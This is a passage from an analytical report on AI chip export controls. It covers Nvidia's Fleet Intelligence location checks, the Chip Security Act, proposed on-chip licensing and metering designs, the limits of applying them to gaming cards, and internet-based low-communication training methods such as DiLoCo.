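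The exclusion uses almost the same words as the exemption in the 2023 export rule, and has the same weakness. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition would need a security mechanism because Nvidia sells it for servers, while an RTX 5090 with the same processor design would not. If a manufacturer sold complete servers containing RTX 5090s, those servers would probably fall under the Act, since the definition includes computers as well as chips. But if a Malaysian company bought the cards separately and installed them in its own racks, the cards would still be excluded as gaming products.

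The Act also excludes products inside the United States, which leaves out cards that people buy in American shops and later smuggle abroad.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's own location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, software for managing large numbers of chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates its general release to May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but it can't change the chips' settings.

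The readings are mostly useful for maintenance. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, they include:

- power use, including short spikes;
- how busy each chip is, and how much of its memory bandwidth it uses;
- the performance of the links between chips;
- heat and airflow problems;
- driver versions and other software settings.

Before the release, an Nvidia official told TRT World that the software estimates location by measuring communication delays to Nvidia's servers. This is the method described above, with Nvidia as the authority that sends the challenges.

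TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips. Signed attestation starts with Blackwell, so identifying a Hopper chip, such as the H100 or H200, depends on data its owner could falsify.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Worldwide sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the software covers only around 1% of the total, even if most of the monitored chips are faster than an H100.

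Customers could at first decline to use Fleet Intelligence. Jacobs concluded that a voluntary system was unlikely to do much against smuggling. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

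*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports a broader requirement, which Nvidia announced on 30 November: all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says the system would let Nvidia verify chips' identity and location during BIS inspections. It adds that Nvidia had announced no penalties for companies that refuse. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia also gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits.

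Nvidia has considerable leverage over these companies because they need a steady supply of new chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US licensing rules were another hurdle for honest buyers, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

The requirement will probably work best against partial diversion, such as a real cloud company buying 10,000 chips and sending 3,000 of them to China. Nvidia could compare the chips that report with its sales records and ask the buyer about any that are missing. Shell companies that never meant to run a data centre would not install the agent, and they don't need a lasting relationship with Nvidia.

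A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

### Objections on cost, security and trust

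The chip industry has objected mainly to the cost. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to reconsider tracking requirements they called burdensome, and to study feasibility before legislating. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies in one industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

The estimated cost of location verification is low compared with the value of the chips. Transformer cites IAPS research suggesting that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that global coverage would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher annual figure is about 4% of the $300 million of hardware in the October 2026 smuggling charges alone. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a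 former firmware engineer at Intel, says the update would not be much work because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware.

These figures come mostly from supporters of location checks and leave out some costs, such as investigating false alarms and handling customers whose networks block outside connections. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill's mandates would cost the private sector less than $214 million a year, but that covers only requests for information from companies that don't need export licences. It excludes what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms themselves, because new licence conditions don't count as mandates under the relevant law. The office expects BIS to need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

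Nvidia now requires its own customers to use tracking, which makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible. A separate team demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. It is less certain how well the method works against an owner determined to defeat it, and Nvidia has not published a test of this.

Another objection is that location checks could make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that required tracking would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the checks use security features the chips already have. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also says the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

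That reply slightly overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a kill switch or other mechanism that may hinder a chip's performance. This wording alone doesn't prohibit the department from requiring one. The exclusion of gaming cards is firmer because it is also part of the definition of a covered product.

China's cybersecurity regulator raised a similar concern about foreign control when it questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the US hidden access to Chinese systems. Nvidia said its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. It has described Fleet Intelligence as software that customers install themselves and can inspect, and that cannot disable a chip.

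Delay-based checks don't need a backdoor, since the chip only has to sign a random number. A customer can read the agent's published code but can't fully inspect the firmware underneath, which Nvidia could change in a later update. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but a foreign government can't easily confirm it. China also has a commercial interest in discouraging its companies from buying American chips.

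Nvidia's practical concern is lost sales. Customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier, whose chips US controls don't cover. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking could instead increase sales, because a government that can verify where chips are can approve more exports. In line with this argument, the June text calls for the department to consider whether chips with security mechanisms should face looser export limits. Which effect would be larger depends on how good the Chinese alternatives become. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

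Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that location checks have downsides and that smugglers may find ways around them, but that the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices. This seems right for data-centre chips. A check that catches even a tenth of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would find 66,000, and to avoid it smugglers have to leave chips disconnected, extract keys or find buyers who don't need Nvidia's support.

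### Millions of private owners

The same check would work much less well on gaming cards in homes. GeForce cards apparently can't yet give the signed reply that the measurement depends on. Even if future cards could, home internet connections have longer delays than those of data centres. Wi-Fi, a busy router or a privacy service that redirects traffic can easily add 20 milliseconds, which adds 2,000 km to the maximum distance. The check then couldn't distinguish a card in a Singapore apartment from one in Hainan.

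Gaming cards also move and change hands for ordinary reasons. A server chip usually stays in one building for years, so a change of location is suspicious. People take gaming laptops on holiday, move abroad with their computers and sell old cards to strangers. They also switch their computers off, sometimes for months. A regulator that investigated all of this would spend most of its time on innocent people, but ignoring it would mean missing real smuggling.

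Suppose a million cards abroad had to confirm their location every month, and 2% of honest owners failed to do so. That would produce 20,000 false alarms a month, or 2,000 for each of the ten extra employees in the budget office's estimate. A data-centre operator with 2,000 missing replies can explain them all at once and let an inspector check. With private owners, each alarm means contacting a different person, whose identity may not be known.

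Nvidia would also have little leverage over gamers, who have already paid for their cards and may not buy new ones for five years, whereas a cloud company that refuses to install Fleet Intelligence risks its supply of new chips. The check would record roughly where owners live and when they travel, which is much more intrusive than recording a data centre's address.

Location checks would not stop workshops in China from rebuilding 4090Ds and 5090D V2s for servers, because those cards are allowed to be in China.

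Large groups of gaming cards are a more realistic target. A Malaysian company with 2,000 RTX 5090s in one building has an address, a power bill and probably a few large suppliers, so inspectors could visit and count the cards without relying on the hardware. The June text lists site audits as an acceptable mechanism but excludes these cards because of how Nvidia markets them. A definition based on where the buyer installs the cards would cover the Malaysian building without requiring anyone to track home computers.

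## Chips that would meter or license their own use

Attestation and location checks only produce a report that someone then has to act on. Several researchers have proposed chips that would enforce a limit themselves by slowing down or stopping when the owner uses up an allowance or lets a permission expire. No inspector or cloud company would need to monitor a gaming card with such a limit, as long as the owner couldn't remove the limit.

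### Offline licences

An offline licence is a signed permission that a chip can check without contacting anyone. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a system made up of the licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip. It works as follows:

1. The authority writes a licence for one chip. The licence gives the chip's device number, a serial number and the amount of work it permits, and the authority signs it with a secret key.
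2. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner can't change, and rejects the licence if it names another device or has an old serial number.
3. The meter subtracts the chip's work from the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the throttle acts until the owner loads a new licence.

The device number stops owners from sharing a licence, and the serial number stops them from using one twice. To get around the system, an owner would have to falsify the meter, disable the throttle or alter the protected memory.

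Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND that slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of switching it off. At that speed, reaching the EU threshold in a year would take 500,000 RTX 5090s instead of 5,000. Intel already sells a related system, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor.

Some existing chips could receive offline licences through a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), by James Petrie, estimates that this could be done within a year. The chip would have to verify its firmware, block older versions from being reinstalled and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's H100 appears to meet all three conditions. Without new hardware, an owner could still defeat the licence by physically attacking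 the chip.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence with a budget and an expiry date. A slow online process issues the licences and a fast process inside the chip enforces them, so a lost internet connection doesn't interrupt work in progress. According to the paper, whoever holds the signing key has the real governing power, because they decide how much work every licensed chip may do.

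### Counters that chips already have

A meter could measure running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory, among other things. O'Gara and colleagues report that Petrie favours clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track, hard to tamper with and a reasonable proxy for the arithmetic done in training.

The cheapest approach is to adapt counters that chips already have. Ansari notes that the H100 tracks its arithmetic, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. A manufacturer could add logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence.

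This is also the weakest approach against a determined owner. Engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them. Monfared and colleagues found that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge such readings. Ansari therefore recommends adapted counters for domestic rules on cooperative cloud companies, but the counters would be a poor basis for limiting a card at home.

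### Off-switches throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking its own licences, to avoid having a single part that an owner could attack.

When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and the chip's results become useless.

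The blocks would take up little of the chip. At the upper figures in the paper, an H100 would need:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip's transistors

The signature check makes up almost all of each block and takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors. Ansari considers this a tight allowance, because protection against attacks that measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage needs extra circuits. The design has room for them, though, since blocks ten times larger would take 5% of the chip's transistors, or 0.5% if the manufacturer used only 1,000 blocks.

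The main design stores only a public key, so an owner would gain nothing by reading the chip's memory. The owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat this for each chip. That is a large improvement over an easily copied attestation key.

Some failures would still affect every chip at once. The blocks might share a design flaw, the chip might have a route for data that no block guards, or someone might insert a back door at the factory. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block in one chip, so that a flaw in one type wouldn't unlock the rest, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for alterations.

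### A guarded processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could count the chip's work, sign statements about it and block work that breaks a rule.

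If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger erasure of the secret keys. The manufacturer could also make the enclosure permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update, for example every three months, and block the chip until the owner installed it.

An owner would have to get through the enclosure undetected or find a flaw in the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found only four products on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

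Heat makes an AI chip harder to enclose than a cryptographic device. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective boundary, or the boundary has to be thin enough to conduct the heat.

Routing data through another processor also takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with its host computer would take about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting its traffic with neighbouring chips about 3%. Encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11%, which is one reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

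### Limits on which chips can work together

A "fixed set" would limit the size of a cluster rather than how much work each chip does. The manufacturer or an authority would approve a group of chips, called a pod. Chips in the pod could exchange data with each other at full speed, but only slowly with anything outside it. Each chip would check the identities of its partners and stop working if it detected an unauthorised change. One proposal that Ansari describes would keep outside traffic below 1 gigabyte per second.

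O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which an authority can raise or lower the number of chips that may communicate. This would make it easier to approve larger projects, but an owner could attack the mechanism that changes the cap. With a strict fixed set, the operator needs a secure way to replace chips, which fail regularly in large clusters.

An owner might need to alter only a few chips, which could act as bridges between pods by passing on the combined results of the other chips in their pods. Training methods that need less communication weaken the limit further, because they can work over the slow connection it still allows.

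The limit of one gigabyte per second would not affect gaming cards in different homes, because it is more than 130 times the home upload speed that Epoch AI assumed (60 megabits per second). Cards in the same building usually exchange data through their host computers, over the same connection that games use to load images and scenery. A manufacturer could restrict that connection, but that would make the card worse for games.

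### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. Physical inspections and cloud companies' usage records are currently deployable, but the designs in this section are much less mature.

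| Design | What an owner would have to defeat | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip meter, including adapted counters | The circuits or firmware that keep the count | Requires R&D |
| Licence enforced by hardware | The meter, the throttle or the protected memory | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Most of the blocks, chip by chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | The enclosure or the guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
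| Fixed set enforced by chips | The checks on a few chips that could bridge two pods | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and companies or governments may have made more progress in private. The ratings also depend on who is attacking the chip. A firmware licence could be ready fairly soon if it only had to resist ordinary software tampering, but it would need much more work to resist a well-funded adversary who had the chip for years.

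Few prototypes are public. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but this is far from a sealed device that controls a chip. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the embedded off-switches or the full FlexHEG design, or tested either against physical attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats FlexHEG as a concept, and recommends pursuing offline licences and fixed sets in parallel with it.

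Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another 4 years. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread 5.5 to 8 years later, between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for FlexHEG built into new chips. They allow 1 to 4 years to change leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive in frontier development. New network cards or other add-on parts could arrive sooner, because companies could install them in servers they already own.

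Falling compute requirements make this delay more serious for consumer hardware. At the threefold yearly decline mentioned earlier, a model that takes 5,000 card-years now would take about 12 after 5.5 years and less than one after 8. A meter might then have to restrict what a person can do with a single gaming card.

### Counting the work of many cards

A compute threshold applies to a whole training run, but a meter on one card counts only that card's work. Suppose 5,000 RTX 5090s train one model for a year and reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Each card's meter would show 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The meters would show the same figure if 5,000 people had each trained a separate small model. Adding the counts makes sense only if someone knows which cards worked on the same model.

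Petrie and Aarne propose a way for chips to keep a joint record. Each chip starts a log with a session number and a count of zero. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches its whole log. The receiving chip adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any session that appears in both. A finished model would come with a list of every chip whose work could have influenced it.

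The log has to list each chip's operations separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000.

The log is small enough even for home connections. At about 28 bytes per chip, it would take up 140 kilobytes for 5,000 cards and 28 megabytes for a million. Uploading the larger log would take about four seconds at 60 megabits per second, a modest delay if the cards exchanged updates every half hour.

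Data from outside the system is a much bigger problem, because a developer could save a half-trained model elsewhere, then reload it as ordinary data and restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest admitting large amounts of outside data only after an auditor has examined it or after a delay. If chips stopped a run at 10^26 FLOP and then imposed a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or more than two years.

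This solution is unrealistic for a gaming computer, where almost all data comes from outside. No auditor could examine every game, video and web page, and nobody would accept a three-month wait for a game update. File size doesn't distinguish AI models from games either, since a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, less than many games. Cards without meters add another gap, because their contributions would arrive as outside data with no count of the computation used.

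### Metering a gaming card

Cost is probably the smallest obstacle to putting a meter in a gaming card. Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers of AI hardware might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. On a $2,000 RTX 5090, those increases would be $20 to $40, $100 and $400. The card's processor has about 92 billion transistors, so 10,000 of Petrie's blocks would take up a slightly smaller share of it than of an H100. An enclosure would be harder to justify on cheaper cards. If it cost $30, it would add 1.5% to the price of an RTX 5090 but 10% to the price of a $300 card.

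Distinguishing games from AI is much harder. A clock-cycle counter runs at the same rate during a game and during training, so a limit on cycles would penalise people who play a lot. Counting only the work of the matrix-multiplying circuits would be fairer, since games use those circuits mainly for image upscaling.

For example, if someone plays for three hours a day and the game keeps those circuits busy for a tenth of that time, they would be busy for 1.25% of the year. A card that trained continuously at 30% of its rated speed would do 24 times as much matrix work. An allowance of 5% of the yearly maximum would not affect the player but would stop the training after two months. Reaching the EU threshold within a year would then take 30,000 cards instead of 5,000.

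That limit would be useful, but an AI developer could avoid much of it by training on a card's ordinary arithmetic circuits instead of its matrix circuits. The RTX 5090's ordinary circuits have about half the rated speed of its matrix circuits for typical training work, so the developer could train at perhaps half speed and would need about 10,000 cards. Metering the ordinary circuits as well would close the gap, but it would also affect games, which use them constantly, and people who render films, run scientific simulations or use AI models at home for harmless purposes.

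A more complex meter could look for the pattern of AI training, but it would be prone to the false alarms and disguises that Rahman and Tajdari found in their tests. Petrie and Aarne note that someone who can test a classifier freely can keep changing a workload until it passes. They suggest keeping old logs and rechecking them with better classifiers. This could expose a hidden training run in a data centre years later, but in a home it would mean storing a long record of what someone did on a private computer.

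Offline use would also be awkward, because Petrie's blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off. That is tolerable for a server that runs for months, but a gaming computer that its owner switches off every night would need a new set of licences each day. If an authority served a million such cards with 10,000 blocks each, it would issue 10 billion licences a day, or about 116,000 a second. A manufacturer could put the blocks only in the matrix circuits, so that an unlicensed card could still show a desktop and run most games, but the ordinary circuits would then remain available for AI.

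One of Petrie's backup designs, which uses no cryptography, would fail under this routine. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and every licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie expects a server to need about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half the bits, and guessing a valid licence would then take about a year. A home computer licensed daily would use 365 licences in its first year and reveal about 84% of the bits, so guessing the rest of a licence would take minutes. Petrie's signature-based blocks don't have this weakness.

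The effect on repair and resale would depend on the design. An enclosure around the processor and memory would make it much harder for workshops to rebuild gaming cards for servers, but trying to replace a failed memory chip could also permanently ruin a $2,000 card. Embedded off-switches would allow ordinary repairs and would stay in the processor if a workshop moved it to another board. The workshop could still add memory, but the rebuilt card would need licences.

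If licences were tied to cards, owners could resell a card without paperwork, although the buyer might find that the previous owner had already used up the year's allowance. Tying licences to people instead would require the authority to record every private sale.

None of these designs would control the cards that people already own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that remote shutdown probably requires manufacturers to harden the chips during production. Gaming cards do check software signatures, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining showed. Nvidia might therefore be able to add a weak licence through a firmware update, but owners could decline to install it. If new cards had meters, older ones might become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid metering.

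Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG would govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. They expect some people to stockpile gaming cards or chips without the mechanism, and would rely on intelligence agencies to find them. O'Gara and colleagues also focus on frontier AI, partly because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Extending their designs to gaming cards would lose the advantage of affecting very few people.

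### Objections and replies

The authority's signing key would be an obvious target. An attacker could steal it to issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy to permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, keeping backups in several countries and requiring several organisations to approve each licence. Licences that last for days would allow time to restore a broken connection.

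These measures conflict, because every backup is another place where the key could be stolen. Shared control is a reasonable compromise. If any three of five organisations could issue a licence, a thief would have to breach three of them, and an attacker who wanted to stop the chips would also have to disable three. This doesn't protect owners if three of the organisations agree to misuse their power.

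Nvidia objects to remote control in principle. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He argues that remote wiping on phones is different because it is optional and the user controls it. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it damaged trust in the security of systems.

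The Clipper Chip is a good warning against secret designs and central access, but it was meant to let the government read private messages, whereas the licence check in Petrie's proposal needs no access to the owner's data. Petrie and colleagues also want the FlexHEG design to be open, so that outsiders can look for back doors. The comparison with the car is harder to answer, because an authority that can refuse a licence can disable someone else's property.

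Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that no single government could use the system for its own political purposes. Another option is to let the chips verify claims without blocking any work. Their list of possible rules includes "irrevocably allowed workloads". A permanent right to play games would fit that category, but the chip would need a reliable way to recognise a game.

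They also argue that governments will impose some oversight anyway if AI proves as dangerous as nuclear weapons technology, and that FlexHEG would be less intrusive than the alternatives. This argument is stronger for a data centre with 100,000 chips than for a teenager's computer, because controlling one gaming card has little benefit and intrudes more on its owner than it would on a company.

Even a simple meter could reveal private information, because a daily record of a card's activity would show when its owner was at home and roughly what the computer was doing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work. Proponents answer that the chip can check its own use and send out only a signed statement, such as one confirming that a model took less than a certain amount of compute. Detailed logs could stay on the device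 unless an investigator needed them after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* explains why proponents don't rely on software for this. Cryptographic methods can in theory prove a claim about a computation without revealing the data, but they still require an extreme amount of computation for AI. Other software checks are easy to tamper with unless the hardware protects them. Ansari still sees an unavoidable conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification. A signed yes-or-no answer protects the owner's privacy well but gives an inspector little to examine if it seems wrong.

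As with location tracking, buyers might also choose other manufacturers. Chinese officials have accused Nvidia of building kill switches into the H20, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, and real remote controls would deepen that distrust. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that gives the United States and a few other producers power over their computers. In a model that Ansari cites, overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's chip development.

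In 2024, CNAS, a US security think tank, proposed that the US exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, a commercial incentive similar to the one suggested for location checks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that on-chip controls could also benefit manufacturers, for example by helping Nvidia keep its cheaper products out of data centres. Some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

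Neither incentive would matter much to someone buying a card for games, who gains nothing from a meter and can choose between Nvidia, AMD and Intel. If only Nvidia's cards had meters, some buyers would switch, so a government would have to require meters from every manufacturer at once. Even then, people could import cards from countries without the rule or buy older ones second-hand.

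## Training one model over the internet on scattered machines

Limiting which chips can exchange data at full speed restricts only training methods that need fast links. Ordinary training needs them, which is why large runs have taken place in data centres. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that need far less communication, and several groups have used these methods to train models on machines connected only by the internet.

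### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually speed up training by running several copies of a model at once, each on its own part of the training data. At each step, every copy computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical.

The gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 72 billion parameters, it takes up 144 GB at 16 bits per parameter. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, data-centre links carry tens of gigabytes a second between servers and hundreds within a server, so the exchange takes seconds. Uploading the gradient over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second takes much longer:

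144 × 10^9 bytes × 8 / (100 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 11,500 seconds, or 3.2 hours

In the 72-billion-parameter run described below, each step took about 40 seconds of computing. If the machines had exchanged full gradients at this speed after every step, they would have been idle more than 99% of the time.

When a model doesn't fit on one chip, the chips training it have to exchange more data. Developers can give each chip a few of the model's layers, but the chips then have to pass intermediate results forward and corrections back for every batch of data. Splitting individual layers between chips takes even more communication, so developers normally do it only within a server.

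Ordinary training must also wait for its slowest participant, as no copy can start the next step until all have finished. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta owned all the chips and could restart from a saved version. Home computers would cause many more interruptions because their owners can switch them off at any time.

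### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that most large internet runs have built on. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its change, Δ.
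4. The sites send each other their changes, which later versions of the method compress, and average them.
5. Every site applies the average, so all copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

new θ = old θ − α × average Δ

The number α sets how much of the change to apply. If α is 1, the result is the average of all the sites' parameters. DiLoCo also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, which gave better results than plain averaging.

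Sites that communicate once every 500 steps instead of every step send 500 times less data. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight sites and a partly trained model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of compute. Raising the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. The results were encouraging, but the largest model they tried had 400 million parameters.

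Later versions reduced the traffic further. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into groups and sends each group at a different time while training continues, which avoids one large transfer at the end of a round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, in which each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and rounds each one to 2 bits. The site keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

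Lidin and colleagues put the compression at more than 146-fold. Applied to 144 GB, this leaves about 1 GB, which takes some 80 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second. The actual files were probably twice as large. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so the average per parameter was:

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits

The 146-fold reduction is relative to 32 bits per parameter, not 16. For 72 billion parameters, each upload is about 2 GB and takes 160 seconds, which is short compared with the 20 minutes that each site spent computing between exchanges.

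Downloading takes longer, because each site needs the changes from all the others. With 17 contributors, the average in this run, each site would download about 32 GB per round, which takes more than eight minutes at 500 megabits per second. But Lidin and colleagues report that the whole exchange took only 70 seconds on average, with connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The figures would be consistent if those limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. The run may therefore be weaker evidence about home internet connections than the reported limits suggest.

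### The main training runs

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which many independent contributors supply the compute. Other writers use the words interchangeably. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, for example, uses "decentralized" for large companies linking their own data centres because no single site has enough electricity. Neither term specifies a kind of chip, and most of the best-known runs used data-centre chips.

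| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Data-centre chips: up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Data-centre chips: about 17 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | Data-centre chips: Google's own, in four US regions | 12 billion | Not published |
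| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Mostly consumer and professional cards: about 60 contributors at a time, plus the operator's machines | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an early demonstration that DiLoCo could train a model with billions of parameters over the internet. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes, then spent about 8 minutes exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

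Covenant-72B appears to be the largest internet run by training compute. Its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens give:

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Anyone with the right hardware could join without prior approval, and at least 70 participants did. To guard against useless or malicious contributions, a validator tested whether a sample of contributions improved the model. It also checked that a contribution helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which a copied contribution would probably not do.

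The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was far from the frontier when it came out. Still, the result shows that infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges can produce a normal model of this size.

The contributors to Covenant-72B were independent, but they used data-centre hardware. A server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and needs industrial power and cooling. The model is often mistaken for one trained on home computers. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter run on "independently owned computers" outside any corporate data centre, and doesn't mention the chips.

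0G Labs (2026) says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second. Its press release doesn't include the number of training tokens or the compute used. A large model trained on little data can take less compute than a small one trained on a lot, so the claimed run can't be compared with those in the table.

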